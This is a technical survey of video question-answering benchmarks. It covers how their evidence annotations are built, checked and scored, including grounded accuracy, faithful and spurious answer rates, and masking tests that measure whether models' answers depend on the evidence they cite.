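In *EG-VQA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pair each span with a sentence describing the event. To save work, they used videos, many of them instructional, that already had time-stamped descriptions. Annotators corrected the times and the text. GPT-4o then wrote questions from the text alone and copied the relevant spans as evidence. The span boundaries therefore follow the steps of the activity rather than the evidence each question needs. In a video about making a battery from lemons, one 19-second segment covers inserting both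 copper wire and paper clips, so a question about the wire alone would get all 19 seconds as evidence.

The ST-Evidence annotations are much finer. For each question, annotators marked the time spans of the evidence and outlined every evidence object six times per second of video. An outline of a ladder excludes the wall visible between the rungs, which a box would include. In one clip, a person falls because a ladder slips, and the evidence is the person and the ladder over 2.4 seconds. That one question requires about 29 outlines (2.4 seconds × 6 per second × 2 objects).

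To reduce the amount of manual annotation, Wang and colleagues took some of their videos from a dataset in which people had already outlined the objects. They also built an automatic annotation system. Compared with the human outlines, its outlines scored 62.8 out of 100 on a measure that averages region overlap and edge accuracy. They use the automatic outlines for training data and human ones for the benchmark.

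Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues (2025) designed every question in *HERBench* to require at least three separate cues from different moments in the video. One type of question identifies a person by appearance and asks about their behaviour. GPT-4o described the person's clothes from the beginning and end of their time on screen and their behaviour from the middle, so a model has to recognise the person in one part of the video and follow them to another. Each question comes with a set of frames that should contain all the necessary cues.

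To check that the questions need several frames, the researchers look for the smallest number of frames with which a model answers correctly. The average is 5.49 frames with one version of Qwen2.5-VL and one method of choosing frames. This number depends on the model as well as the question, since a weak model may need extra frames to notice a cue, and a lucky guess from one frame is counted as if the question needed only one.

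Synthetic videos avoid manual marking. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) uses simulated five-second videos of coloured objects that slide across a table and collide. The simulator records the position of every object and the time of every collision. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from these records, for example by selecting the metal objects, keeping those that are moving at the end and counting them. A tester can run the program, note which objects and events it uses, and look up where they are in each frame.

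Such regions are exact, but only relative to a definition of cause. In *CLEVRER*, an object's collision counts as a cause of that object's next collision. If a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the first collision is a cause of the second, even if the sphere only grazed the cube and would have hit the cylinder anyway. A person asked what caused the second collision might not mention the cube.

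| Benchmark | What the annotation gives | Questions | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaST-Bench | time spans and one box per second for each object | 2,066 | 1,015 |
| NExT-GQA (test set) | time spans | 5,553 | 990 |
| EG-VQA | time spans and event descriptions | 11,838 | 2,067 |
| ST-Evidence | time spans and six outlines per second for each object | 4,004 | 2,896 |
| HERBench | frames that contain the cues | 26,806 | 336 |
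| CLEVRER | every position and collision, and a program for each question | over 300,000 | 20,000 |

The two largest sets rely mostly on programs to produce the questions. Zhang and colleagues say *CaST-Bench* would be hard to enlarge because people would have to repeat several rounds of checking. ST-Evidence also includes questions from *CLEVRER* with human annotations, so researchers could compare those annotations with the regions from the programs and measure how much evidence people miss.

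### Where an event begins and ends

Two careful annotators can mark different times for the same event. One might say that a violinist starts playing when she lifts the bow, and another when it touches the strings. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of such differences by asking three people to answer 200 of the *EG-VQA* questions and mark the evidence. Each person's spans were scored with F1, which combines the share of their spans that match the annotation with the share of annotated spans that they found. Two spans match if their overlap divided by their combined extent (IoU) reaches a threshold.

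| Required IoU | Average human F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3 |
| 0.3 | 89.5 |
| 0.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.5 |

People nearly always found roughly the right moments, but fewer than half of their spans matched at the strictest threshold. The annotation is therefore good evidence of roughly when an event happens, but weak evidence of its exact start and end.

How much a disagreement matters depends on the length of the event. If two spans both last L seconds and one starts d seconds after the other, then

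IoU = (L − d) / (L + d).

Two spans of equal length reach an intersection over union of 0.7 only if one is shifted from the other by at most about 18% of that length. The average span in *EG-VQA* lasts 34.4 seconds, which allows a shift of about six seconds. The average in *NExT-GQA* is 6.7 seconds, which allows only 1.2 seconds, so disagreement about when an action such as a bow stroke begins could decide whether two people's spans match.

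Boundaries also matter when a tester masks the evidence. If the span starts too late, the video still shows the violinist lifting her bow, and a model can guess the rest. Masking an extra second at each end would prevent this but also hide more of whatever else is happening.

### When the evidence is an absence

Some answers are correct because something doesn't happen. If a violinist is only posing, the evidence is that the bow stays still. This absence has a location in the frame, so an annotator can record it by marking the bow for the whole clip, and hiding that region removes the evidence. *CaST-Bench* includes a similar case, where a toy vehicle moves because an adult pushes it. Part of the evidence is that the child on the toy isn't moving it, and the annotation marks the child for as long as the toy moves.

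An action that never occurs in the video has no region to annotate. One of the *HERBench* tasks lists several actions and asks which one didn't happen. Strictly speaking, the evidence is the whole video, since the missing action could have occurred at any moment. A few frames can still settle the question if they show all the other actions, because only one option is then left. People who answered from the supplied frames got 92.8% of these questions right. But the frames prove the answer only when combined with the list of options, so they wouldn't help with an open question such as "Did anyone wash a cup?"

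The causal region for a counting question should include every object the program had to check, not just the ones it counted. Suppose the answer to "How many metal objects are moving when the video ends?" is two. The *CLEVRER* program ends with the two moving metal objects, but the answer also depends on no other object being both metal and moving. If only those two are marked and a tester covers a rubber cube outside the marked region, the model can no longer tell that the cube isn't metal.

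The annotated evidence for a hypothetical question may only suggest the answer. *CaST-Bench* includes a question about what would happen if a toddler suddenly ran away, and the annotation marks a man bending over close to the toddler. His position makes it likely that he would run after the child, but no part of the video shows this. A correct answer rests partly on what people know about parents and toddlers. In *CLEVRER*, researchers can check hypothetical answers more directly by removing an object and running the simulation again.

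Several benchmarks avoid part of this problem by excluding certain questions. ST-Evidence leaves out questions whose evidence fills the whole video. NExT-GQA leaves out descriptive questions, and *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) explains that the answers to such questions concern the whole video or are visible throughout. These exclusions make the annotations clearer, but the benchmarks can't test how models handle evidence spread over an entire video.

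### How many annotations are wrong

*EG-VQA* went through one of the larger published checks. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first scored each question, answer and piece of evidence against the text descriptions, and people decided cases where the models disagreed. Annotators then compared 1,000 of the remaining questions with the videos. They accepted 932 unchanged, corrected 24 and removed 44. If the questions outside this sample have the same error rate, about 480 of them have a serious fault, such as evidence that doesn't support the answer.

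This result also shows the limits of screening annotations with models. The two models could check whether a question fit the description, but if the description was wrong, both could still pass a faulty question.

During the construction of *HERBench*, experts examined 15% of the questions and rejected 17.8% of this sample. A question failed if it didn't need three different frames, had more than one defensible answer, or described a person's appearance in a way that revealed their behaviour. In a later check of 2,160 questions, annotators answered from the supplied frames, then saw the official answer and could report problems. They reported wrongly located evidence in 1.9% of the questions, a wrong answer in 0.8% and an ambiguous question in 2.7%.

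The two checks looked for different faults. The second did not require anyone to confirm that a question needs three cues, and seeing the official answer first may have made people less likely to object. Its figures are therefore probably a lower limit on the faults. The rate from the first check may no longer apply to the published set, because the researchers removed or corrected the faults they found.

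The second check also tested whether the evidence is sufficient. People who saw only the supplied frames and some irrelevant ones, not the video, answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the frames are nearly always enough for a person. The masking filter tests whether a model can answer without the evidence. Neither test alone shows that an annotation contains everything needed and nothing more.

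*HERBench* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for a separate group that watched the full videos. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, measures agreement on answers, and people can choose the same answer while relying on different parts of the video. To measure agreement on evidence, two people would have to mark the evidence for the same questions independently, without seeing a model's suggestions. A reviewer who starts from a finished causal chain may accept it because it is plausible and not look for missing pieces.

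### When a model takes a test it helped to write

Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the videos for *CaST-Bench*, drafted the descriptions and wrote the questions, and Zhang and colleagues then tested the same model on the benchmark. Similarly, the largest Qwen3-VL model helped select the questions for ST-Evidence and wrote some of them, and it was also tested on that benchmark.

Testing a model on questions it wrote could favor it in at least two ways. Its questions may cover events it detects well and omit those it misses. It may also select the same evidence when answering as it did when writing the question, and so match the annotation more often than another model whose selection is equally reasonable. But filtering can put it at a disadvantage if it also runs the filters, because they remove questions it could answer from the wording or background alone and keep those that only other models can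 answer that way.

The scores on *CaST-Bench* don't show which effect is stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct answers, but GPT-5 matched the marked evidence better. Gemini may be better at these questions and worse at writing boxes.

To measure how much models benefit from questions written by their own family, researchers could have two model families write questions about the same videos. Suppose model A scores 58% on its own family's questions and 50% on family B's, while model B scores 52% and 54% on the same two sets. Model A leads by 6 points on its own family's questions and trails by 4 on the other family's. A difference in model quality or question difficulty can't explain this 10-point swing by itself, because a better model would lead on both sets and a harder set would lower both models' scores. The swing would suggest that models do better on their own family's questions.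 The same comparison would work for evidence if each family's causal chains were the reference for half of the questions.

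## Scoring an answer together with the evidence the model points to

Once a benchmark has annotated evidence, testers can ask a model for an answer and for the part of the video that supports it, given as a time span, a set of boxes or both. Joint scoring counts a correct answer as supported only if the model's evidence overlaps the annotation by a set amount. This rule is meant to separate answers based on the evidence from answers reached some other way, but it directly measures how well the model locates the annotated evidence.

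### A correct answer with a matching time span

Suppose the question is whether a violinist is playing or posing, and an annotator has marked seconds 10 to 16, when she draws the bow. A model answers "playing" and points to seconds 12 to 20. The two spans share 4 seconds (12 to 16) and together cover 10 seconds (10 to 20), so

IoU = 4 / 10 = 0.4.

A more lenient measure, intersection over prediction (IoP), divides the overlap by the length of the model's own span, which gives 4 / 8 = 0.5. IoP doesn't penalise a model for leaving out part of the evidence. If the model had pointed only to seconds 13 to 14, its IoP would be 1 but its IoU only 1/6, or 0.17.

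Xiao and colleagues used IoP in an early joint score, grounded accuracy, for NExT-GQA, their set of everyday videos with hand-marked spans. This score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly while pointing to a span with an IoP of at least 0.5. Random choices score 1.7%, because a random span reaches that IoP for 8.7% of the questions and a random answer is right one time in five.

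*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fine-Grained Evidence Disentanglement in VideoQA* (Du, Krim and colleagues, 2026) collects NExT-GQA scores for people and models. People reach a grounded accuracy of 82.1%. Models trained without labelled spans or other extra resources score between 10.2% and 27.9%, and the highest score belongs to the paper's own model, CREDiT. An older model, VGT, scores 14.4% despite a mean IoU of only 3.0%, so very short spans can earn credit.

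The highest model score in the collection is 61.9%, for VideoChat-R1.5, whose training included labelled spans from NExT-GQA. But in *EG-VQA*, Huang and colleagues report a grounded accuracy of just 9.1% for the same model, although it answered 77.9% of the questions correctly. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from different prompts, output formats or overlap rules. Until the cause is known, neither figure is a reliable measure of how well the model points to the right evidence.

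The collected scores also show whether correct answers and good spans tend to occur on the same questions. If the two were unrelated, grounded accuracy would equal ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of spans that pass. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Spans that pass | Expected if unrelated | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeViLA | 68.1 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
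| CRA | 70.2 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| LeAdQA | 67.7 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| CREDiT | 70.4 | 41.1 | 28.9 | 27.9 |

All four models are within about one point of the expected value. CREDiT was right on 68% of the questions where its span passed and 72% of those where the span failed. Whether these models point to the right moment is therefore almost unrelated to whether they answer correctly. They may still use the right moments and report other ones, but the spans they report don't reliably show which moments they used.

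### Faithful and spurious answers in CaST-Bench

A single span is not enough for *CaST-Bench*, where the evidence usually involves several people or objects at different times. For each one, called an instance, the model gives time spans and one box per second. Zhang and colleagues first calculate the overlap between every instance the model points to and every annotated instance:

overlap = temporal IoU × average IoU of the boxes in the seconds that both cover.

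A program pairs the two instances with the highest overlap, sets them aside and repeats this until no overlapping pairs are left. The instance-matched overlap is the sum over all pairs divided by the number of annotated instances, so an instance that the model missed counts as zero. Two rates then combine this score with the answer, using a threshold τ:

- Faithful answer rate = share of all questions with a correct answer and an instance-matched overlap of at least τ
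- Spurious answer rate = share of all questions with a correct answer where every instance the model points to has an overlap below τ

In the earlier question about why a woman stopped, the annotated evidence is the woman waiting and a child bending down. A model could answer correctly but point only to the woman, with a temporal IoU of 0.5 and an average box IoU of 0.5. Her overlap would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the child's would be 0, so the instance-matched overlap would be (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.1, so this answer would count as faithful even though the model never pointed to the child, who is the reason the woman stopped.

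The two rates need not add up to accuracy. If the woman's overlap were 0.15, the average would be 0.075, too low for the answer to count as faithful. It wouldn't count as spurious either, because one instance would still be above 0.1. The table shows the main results in percent.

| | Accuracy | Faithful | Spurious | Neither | Faithful share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9 | – | – | – | – |
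| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 | 7.6 | 42.3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 12.7 | 32.9 | 0.7 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6 | 10.0 | 33.4 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3 | 2.8 | 42.3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| InternVL-3.5-30B | 44.5 | 0.5 | 44.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.2 | 6.3 | 30.8 | 0.1 | 17 |

The sum can be lower than accuracy but never higher, because an average of at least τ requires at least one instance at or above τ. For another model, MiMo-VL, the published rates add up to 34.2%, but its accuracy is 32.2%, so one of its figures must be wrong.

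Zhang and colleagues note that larger models in several families have higher spurious rates. This is partly because the larger models give more correct answers. GPT-5 has a higher spurious rate than GPT-5 mini, but a smaller share of its correct answers are spurious (71%, compared with 83%).

The models locate evidence less accurately in space than in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average instance-matched overlap of 2.5% for time and place together and 21.5% for time alone. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average IoU of only about 0.11 between its boxes and the matched annotations. For GPT-5, the result is 0.16. The temporal scores are also low, probably largely because the models missed some instances completely. Marking an entire average-length video would give a temporal IoU of about 0.4, since a typical piece of evidence lasts 5.65 of 13.68 seconds.

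To see how much the missing evidence matters, Zhang and colleagues gave four models the annotated causal chain along with the video. With those facts, the models could often draw the right conclusion. Gemini's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 75.6%, and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 71.9%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the least of the four, rising from 41.1% to 59.7%.

However, the causal chain contains written descriptions as well as times and boxes. A language model had removed any wording that gave the answer away, but a plain description can still point to one option. If it mentions a person crouching by a child's shoe, a model can easily pick the option about adjusting the shoe without using the video. Testing the models on the descriptions without the video, and on the boxes without the descriptions, would show how much of the 25-point gain comes from reading the descriptions.

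### Written evidence and outlined objects

*EG-VQA* has no answer options. The model writes its own answer and supports it with time spans and a short description of what happens in each. Huang and colleagues score the spans with F1, and a stricter version, EG-F1, also requires the model's description to be similar in meaning to the annotated one. Their joint score is

joint score = 100 × average of (answer score × evidence score),

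where the answer score is 1, 0.5 or 0 for a correct, partly correct or wrong answer. The evidence score gives partial credit based on the temporal IoU multiplied by the similarity of the descriptions. If a correct answer comes with one piece of evidence that has an IoU of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.7, the question earns 0.42. In the table, partly correct answers count half towards accuracy, and F1 and EG-F1 are averages over several thresholds.

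| | Accuracy | F1 | EG-F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.0 | 73.8 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 15.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| EG-Reasoner | 42.7 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.6 | 20.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus are from 2026, but neither was among the strongest models at the end of that year. GPT-5.6 Luna is less than a point more accurate than the much older GPT-4o, but its F1 is twice as high. EG-Reasoner, a small model that Huang and colleagues trained to cite evidence, has the best evidence scores of any model. The human joint score of 33.8 is a more realistic target than 100 because even people seldom match the annotated times and wording closely.

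Wang and colleagues require more precise evidence in ST-Evidence, where models have to give time spans and outline the objects. Models produce this evidence themselves in one part of the benchmark, while in the other, which uses different questions, they choose the time span and the outline from four candidates each. The accuracy figures below come from the first part. The time score is the average of mean IoU and mean IoP, and the outline score combines region overlap with edge accuracy.

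| Model | Accuracy | Time score | Outline score | Right time chosen (%) | Right outline chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7 | 49.9 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.6 | 44.5 | 41.9 | 71.0 | 86.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 82.6 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 50.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 35.2 | 42.9 | 78.8 | 36.3 |
| UniPixel-7B | 75.0 | 1.9 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 22.0 |

Wang and colleagues report these scores separately, so we can't tell how many of the correct answers came with good evidence. How a model compares with others also depends on the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash is about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at producing outlines, but scores 45 points lower at choosing them.

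Part of the reason may be that the general models don't draw the outlines themselves. They describe the objects in words, and a small segmentation model, UniPixel-3B, turns the descriptions into outlines. On 100 samples, this method scored 25.6 out of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions and 44.7 with descriptions written by people. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scores are low mainly because the language model fails to identify the right objects. But human descriptions still left the score 55.3 points short of 100, so the segmentation model limits the scores at least as much as Gemini's descriptions do.

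### How the threshold changes the result

The faithful and spurious rates for *CaST-Bench* are available only for a threshold of 0.1. In the example of the woman who stopped, her overlap was 0.25 and the average over both instances was 0.125. That average is only slightly above the threshold, so a somewhat higher threshold could change the result.

| Threshold | Average over both instances (0.125) | Woman alone (0.25) | Label of the correct answer |
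|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | passes | passes | faithful |
| 0.2 | fails | passes | neither |
| 0.3 | fails | fails | spurious |

The same answer with the same boxes can thus receive any of the three labels. A higher threshold can only lower the faithful rate and raise the spurious rate, so a claim like "42% of the answers are spurious" is meaningless without the threshold.

The threshold can also change which model looks better. These are the F1 scores for time spans in *EG-VQA*.

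| Required IoU | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.1 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 | 41.9 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.7 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash at the lowest threshold and lower at all the others. GPT-4o seems to find roughly the right part of the video more often but to mark it less precisely. People score 1.6 times as high as GPT-5.6 Luna at a threshold of 0.1 and more than four times as high at 0.7.

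The similarity threshold for the descriptions has an even larger effect. With the required IoU at 0.3, raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the human EG-F1 from 84.6 to 47.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 25.6 to 4.1. The people marked the same moments in both cases, so their score fell only because of how they described them. Many annotated descriptions are very short, such as "Roll the lemons", and a longer but accurate sentence may not be similar enough to match. At the stricter threshold, EG-F1 partly measures whether a model writes in the style of the annotations.

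### Asking about facts instead of locations

Testers can check a model's evidence without boxes or timestamps by asking it about the facts that an answer depends on. *Tracking the Truth* (Cao, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this with STEMO-Bench, which has 977 target questions about 88 videos. One target question asks whether the player in the red shirt, number 66, passes the ball to number 27 before number 27 scores. Its three sub-questions ask whether number 66 wears a red shirt, whether he passes to number 27 and whether number 27 scores. Human reviewers checked that the sub-questions for each target are necessary and together sufficient to answer it.

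Cao and colleagues describe a model as consistent only if it gets these intermediate steps right, but their formula gives partial credit. For each correctly answered target question, the formula takes the share of sub-questions the model also got right, then averages these shares. If a model answers the target and two of its three sub-questions correctly, its consistency on that target is 67%.

| Model | Target questions correct (%) | All sub-questions correct (%) | Consistency (%) |
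|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.4 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 54.7 | 74.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.3 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.5 | 43.2 | 70.5 |

A model that worked out its answers from the necessary facts, and reported those facts correctly, would have a consistency near 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 69.2%, only about four points above its accuracy on all sub-questions. If a correct answer counted only when all its sub-questions were also right, the score would fall to about 0.692³ = 33%, assuming three sub-questions per target and independent errors.

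Badly drawn boxes don't affect this method, but the sub-questions introduce other shortcuts. In the football example, the correct answer to all three is yes, so a model that always answers yes would appear fully consistent. A model can also answer each sub-question correctly without having used those facts to answer the target question.

*MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) divides the evidence into pieces that a model can select. Its benchmark has 195 short social-media videos, each with a claim that the model must classify as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from the evidence. Each video has about 28 pieces of evidence, which are segments of the speech transcript, web search results and written descriptions of frames. The method adds the most relevant pieces one at a time until the model rates the evidence as sufficient with a confidence of at least 0.8. It then removes any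 piece the model doesn't need.

To check the selection, three annotators each chose a small set of evidence they considered sufficient, and the researchers kept the pieces chosen by at least two annotators. They compared the result with the original selection using the Jaccard index, which is IoU applied to sets. If a model selects four pieces, including all three that the people chose, the index is 3/4 = 0.75. The average over all videos was 0.88, and 72% of the sets matched exactly. The sets matched this closely even though, as Chen and colleagues point out, different small sets can support the same verdict.

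Yet the same method, using Claude Sonnet 4, reached the right verdict for only 54.4% of the videos. Unlike the model, the annotators knew the correct verdict when they chose their evidence, so selecting the same pieces was not enough for the model to reach the same conclusion. Giving the model nearly all the evidence raised accuracy only to 56.9%.

### Pointing ability and evidence use

A low faithful rate can come from poor evidence use or from poor pointing. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Model A uses the annotated evidence for 40 of its correct answers but gives an acceptable box for only 8 of those 40. Model B uses the evidence for only 8 of its correct answers but gives an acceptable box for all 8. If neither gives an acceptable box for its other correct answers, both have a faithful rate of 8% and a spurious rate of 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates on *CaST-Bench*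 are almost exactly these, so we can't tell from them whether it is more like Model A or Model B.

Producing boxes is probably a large part of the problem. InternVL-2.5 copied the placeholders from the *CaST-Bench* answer template instead of filling in numbers, and InternVL-3.5 repeatedly gave the same coordinates. The published prompt asks for whole-number coordinates without naming a scale, so two models could give different numbers for the same box, one using pixels and the other thousandths of the frame. Unless the scoring program converts the scales, one of them would fail. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that larger models may attend to the right evidence but be unable to express it.

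Results on the other benchmarks support this view. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right outline 87% of the time in ST-Evidence, so it can often recognise evidence that it might not be able to outline. In *EG-VQA*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy falls from 28.0% to 4.4% without the video and to 2.0% with an unrelated one. Most of its correct answers therefore depend on something in the right video, even though its EG-F1 is only 3.3. This test doesn't show whether they depend on the annotated evidence.

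A high faithful rate can also be misleading, because a model that infers "playing the violin" from the concert stage can still find the violin afterwards and draw a box around it. *CaST-Bench* requires the evidence before the answer, but the model has already read the options and may have chosen one before it writes anything. The question can also reveal part of the evidence. In the example of the woman who stopped, the question names the woman, and a box around her was enough for the answer to count as faithful. A stricter rule would also require a match for the cause.

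"Faithful" also has a different meaning here than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work, where a faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. When asked how customers in a shop know where to line up, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed to arrows on the floor and gave them as its answer. The arrows mark product sections, and the customers follow the existing queue. Gemini may have reported exactly what misled it, but because its answer was wrong, the explanation does not count toward the faithful answer rate.

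A model's choice of evidence is more informative if the model has to answer from that evidence alone. In *MiniVer-V*, the final verdict step receives only the claim and the selected pieces, so the rest of the video can't influence that step directly, although general knowledge still can. CREDiT similarly passes only the video features it selects to its language model, but an earlier step has already mixed information from across the video into each feature. If the model selects only a feature for the violin, that feature may also carry information about the stage, and the model could answer from that instead.

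## Hiding the evidence and counting changed answers

A model that draws a correct box around the violin may still have based its answer on the concert stage. To check whether the answer depends on the violin, a tester can black out the violin and ask the question again. A changed answer suggests that the violin mattered, but blacking out any part of the picture may change the answer. The tester therefore also needs a version of the clip with an area of the same size blacked out over something else.

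### Three runs and a subtraction

The full test has five steps:

1. Run the model on the intact videos and keep the questions it answers correctly.
2. Black out the evidence in each video and run the model again.
3. Black out an area of the same size elsewhere, for the same length of time, and run the model a third time. This area is the size-matched control.
4. For each kind of mask, calculate the flip rate, which is the share of the originally correct answers that are now wrong.
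5. Subtract the control's flip rate from the flip rate for the evidence. The result is the flip-rate gap.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on the intact videos, and the two masks affect those 80 as follows.

| Answer after masking | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong only with the evidence hidden | 28 |
| Wrong only with the control area hidden | 4 |
| Wrong in both cases | 4 |
| Right in both cases | 44 |

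The flip rates are 32/80 = 40% for the evidence and 8/80 = 10% for the control, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap can't exceed the flip rate for the evidence. If hiding the evidence flips only 2% of the answers, the gap is at most 2 points, whatever the control. The masking filter for *CaST-Bench* has neither the first run nor the third, so it can't produce a gap.

Counting changed answers shows more than comparing accuracy before and after, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. *REEL* (2026) compared answers from video frames with answers from text given in their place. Average accuracy differed by less than two points, but 28.7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) found changes in both directions after only compressing the videos. The flip rate here counts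 only changes from right to wrong, and the control shows how many of these any mask of that size would cause.

Flip rates also depend on the number of options. With two options, a model that loses all its evidence and guesses is still right half the time, so about 50% of its answers flip. With five options, about 80% flip.

The idea comes from research on text. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, tests explanations that consist of a passage from a language model's input. Its comprehensiveness score measures how much the model's probability for its answer falls when the passage is removed, and its sufficiency score measures how much it falls when only the passage is kept. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the passage and 0.85 for the passage alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. The best explanations have high comprehensiveness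 and low sufficiency scores. For images, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) introduced FPVG, which compares removing the objects that annotators marked as relevant to a question with removing irrelevant ones. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy describe their video test as a comprehensiveness test with a random baseline of the same size.

### When every frame is black

The simplest mask covers the whole video. A model's black-frame drop is the accuracy it loses when every frame is black. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call this the "blind gap", but Korkut and colleagues use that name for accuracy without the video minus chance. If chance is 20% and a model scores 50% without the video and 70% with it, its Blind Gap by Korkut and colleagues' definition is 30 points, while its black-frame drop is about 20. A model that answered every question from its wording alone would have a large Blind Gap and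 no black-frame drop.

The example assumes that black frames affect a model in the same way as no video. Piercy and colleagues found that accuracy was nearly the same in both cases. On EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about first-person videos, it was 48.4% with a black screen and 47.6% with no video. On Video-MME-v2, the figures were 26.5% and 26.4%.

Lee measured the black-frame drop on MVBench for models with 2 to 78 billion parameters. Accuracy depended strongly on the video for questions about visible attributes, but for temporal reasoning questions it was close to accuracy with a black screen. A model that can't follow the events may do equally badly with and without the video, so the small drop on temporal questions doesn't prove that they can be answered from their wording alone.

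A large drop in accuracy on black frames doesn't show which part of the video a model needs. Only masking particular regions can test that.

### Hiding the evidence from a strong model

In *TwinPast*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 model configurations, including Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's late-2026 models, on videos with annotated regions masked. *TwinPast* has 350 pairs of videos. The two videos in each pair have the same ending, question and options but different earlier events, so their correct answers differ. For 175 of the pairs, annotators drew rectangles around whatever decides the answer. The researchers covered these rectangles in grey, or covered equal areas elsewhere as a control. Both videos in a pair received the same mask at the same times, so the mask couldn't reveal which video was which. The scores are pair accuracies in percent.

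| Model | Intact videos | Control area hidden | Evidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.4 | 90.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 82.9 | 81.7 | 12.0 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 82.3 | 81.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.7 | 32.0 | 1.1 |

Gemini's accuracy on single videos puts bounds on its flip rates. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 46.3% with the evidence hidden, so between 51% and 56% of its correct answers flipped, depending on how many of its few wrong answers became right. That is close to the most one could expect, because many pairs have only two options and random guessing would be right on about 40% of the videos. With the control area hidden, accuracy was 94.6%, so at most 6% of its correct answers flipped.

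This result follows partly from the design. The two videos in a pair differ as little as possible outside the marked events, so hiding those events leaves hardly anything to tell them apart. Masking is more useful for checking whether the videos also differ by accident, for example in lighting, since a model could use such differences even with the marked evidence hidden. Gemini's remaining 18.9% is close to the 17.8% that Yang and colleagues calculate for random guessing on the full benchmark, so there is little sign of such differences.

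### Masking the boxes a model cites

Few videos come with annotated evidence, so Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy mask the regions that a model cites. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to write a chain of steps before answering. Each step contains a sub-question, a short answer, a time span and a bounding box.

The training chains for CLEVRER, the simulated videos of colliding objects, came from the programs that compute the answers. For NExT-QA, the set of everyday videos, a larger model given the correct answer wrote the steps, and an object detector drew the boxes.

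In their self-citation test, the first run records the boxes a model cites. The second run blacks out those boxes in the same video, and the third instead blacks out boxes of the same size at random positions in the same frames. The model writes a new chain each time, but only its answer counts. The models mostly judged each answer option separately as yes or no, so the flip rates below are mainly the shares of correct yes-or-no judgements that changed. The researchers also tested other masks. All figures are percentages, except the gaps, which are in percentage points and come from unrounded rates.

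| What is blacked out | Benchmark | Flip rate | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated evidence boxes | CLEVRER | 14.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Boxes the model cites | CLEVRER | 9.7 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Decisive object, in every frame | CLEVRER | 56.3 | 6.7 | 49.5 |
| Boxes the model cites | NExT-QA | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Cited object, in every frame | NExT-QA | 10.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Hiding the cited boxes flipped about twice as many correct answers as the control did on *CLEVRER*, but made almost no difference on NExT-QA. Each result comes from a group of five trained models, and the two groups share three models. The contrast also appears in one model trained on both kinds of chain, which had a gap of 8.9 points on *CLEVRER* and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

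Badly placed boxes don't seem to explain the NExT-QA result. The boxes pass the usual grounding check, in which a detector looks for the named object again. In steps where the detector found the object, its box and the cited box had an IoU of at least 0.5 about 60% of the time, compared with less than 20% for random boxes. This check is loose, and when one of the researchers judged 301 steps by eye, only 52% of the boxes were on the named object. But even in the chains where every box matched the detector's, the gap was at most 1.1 points.

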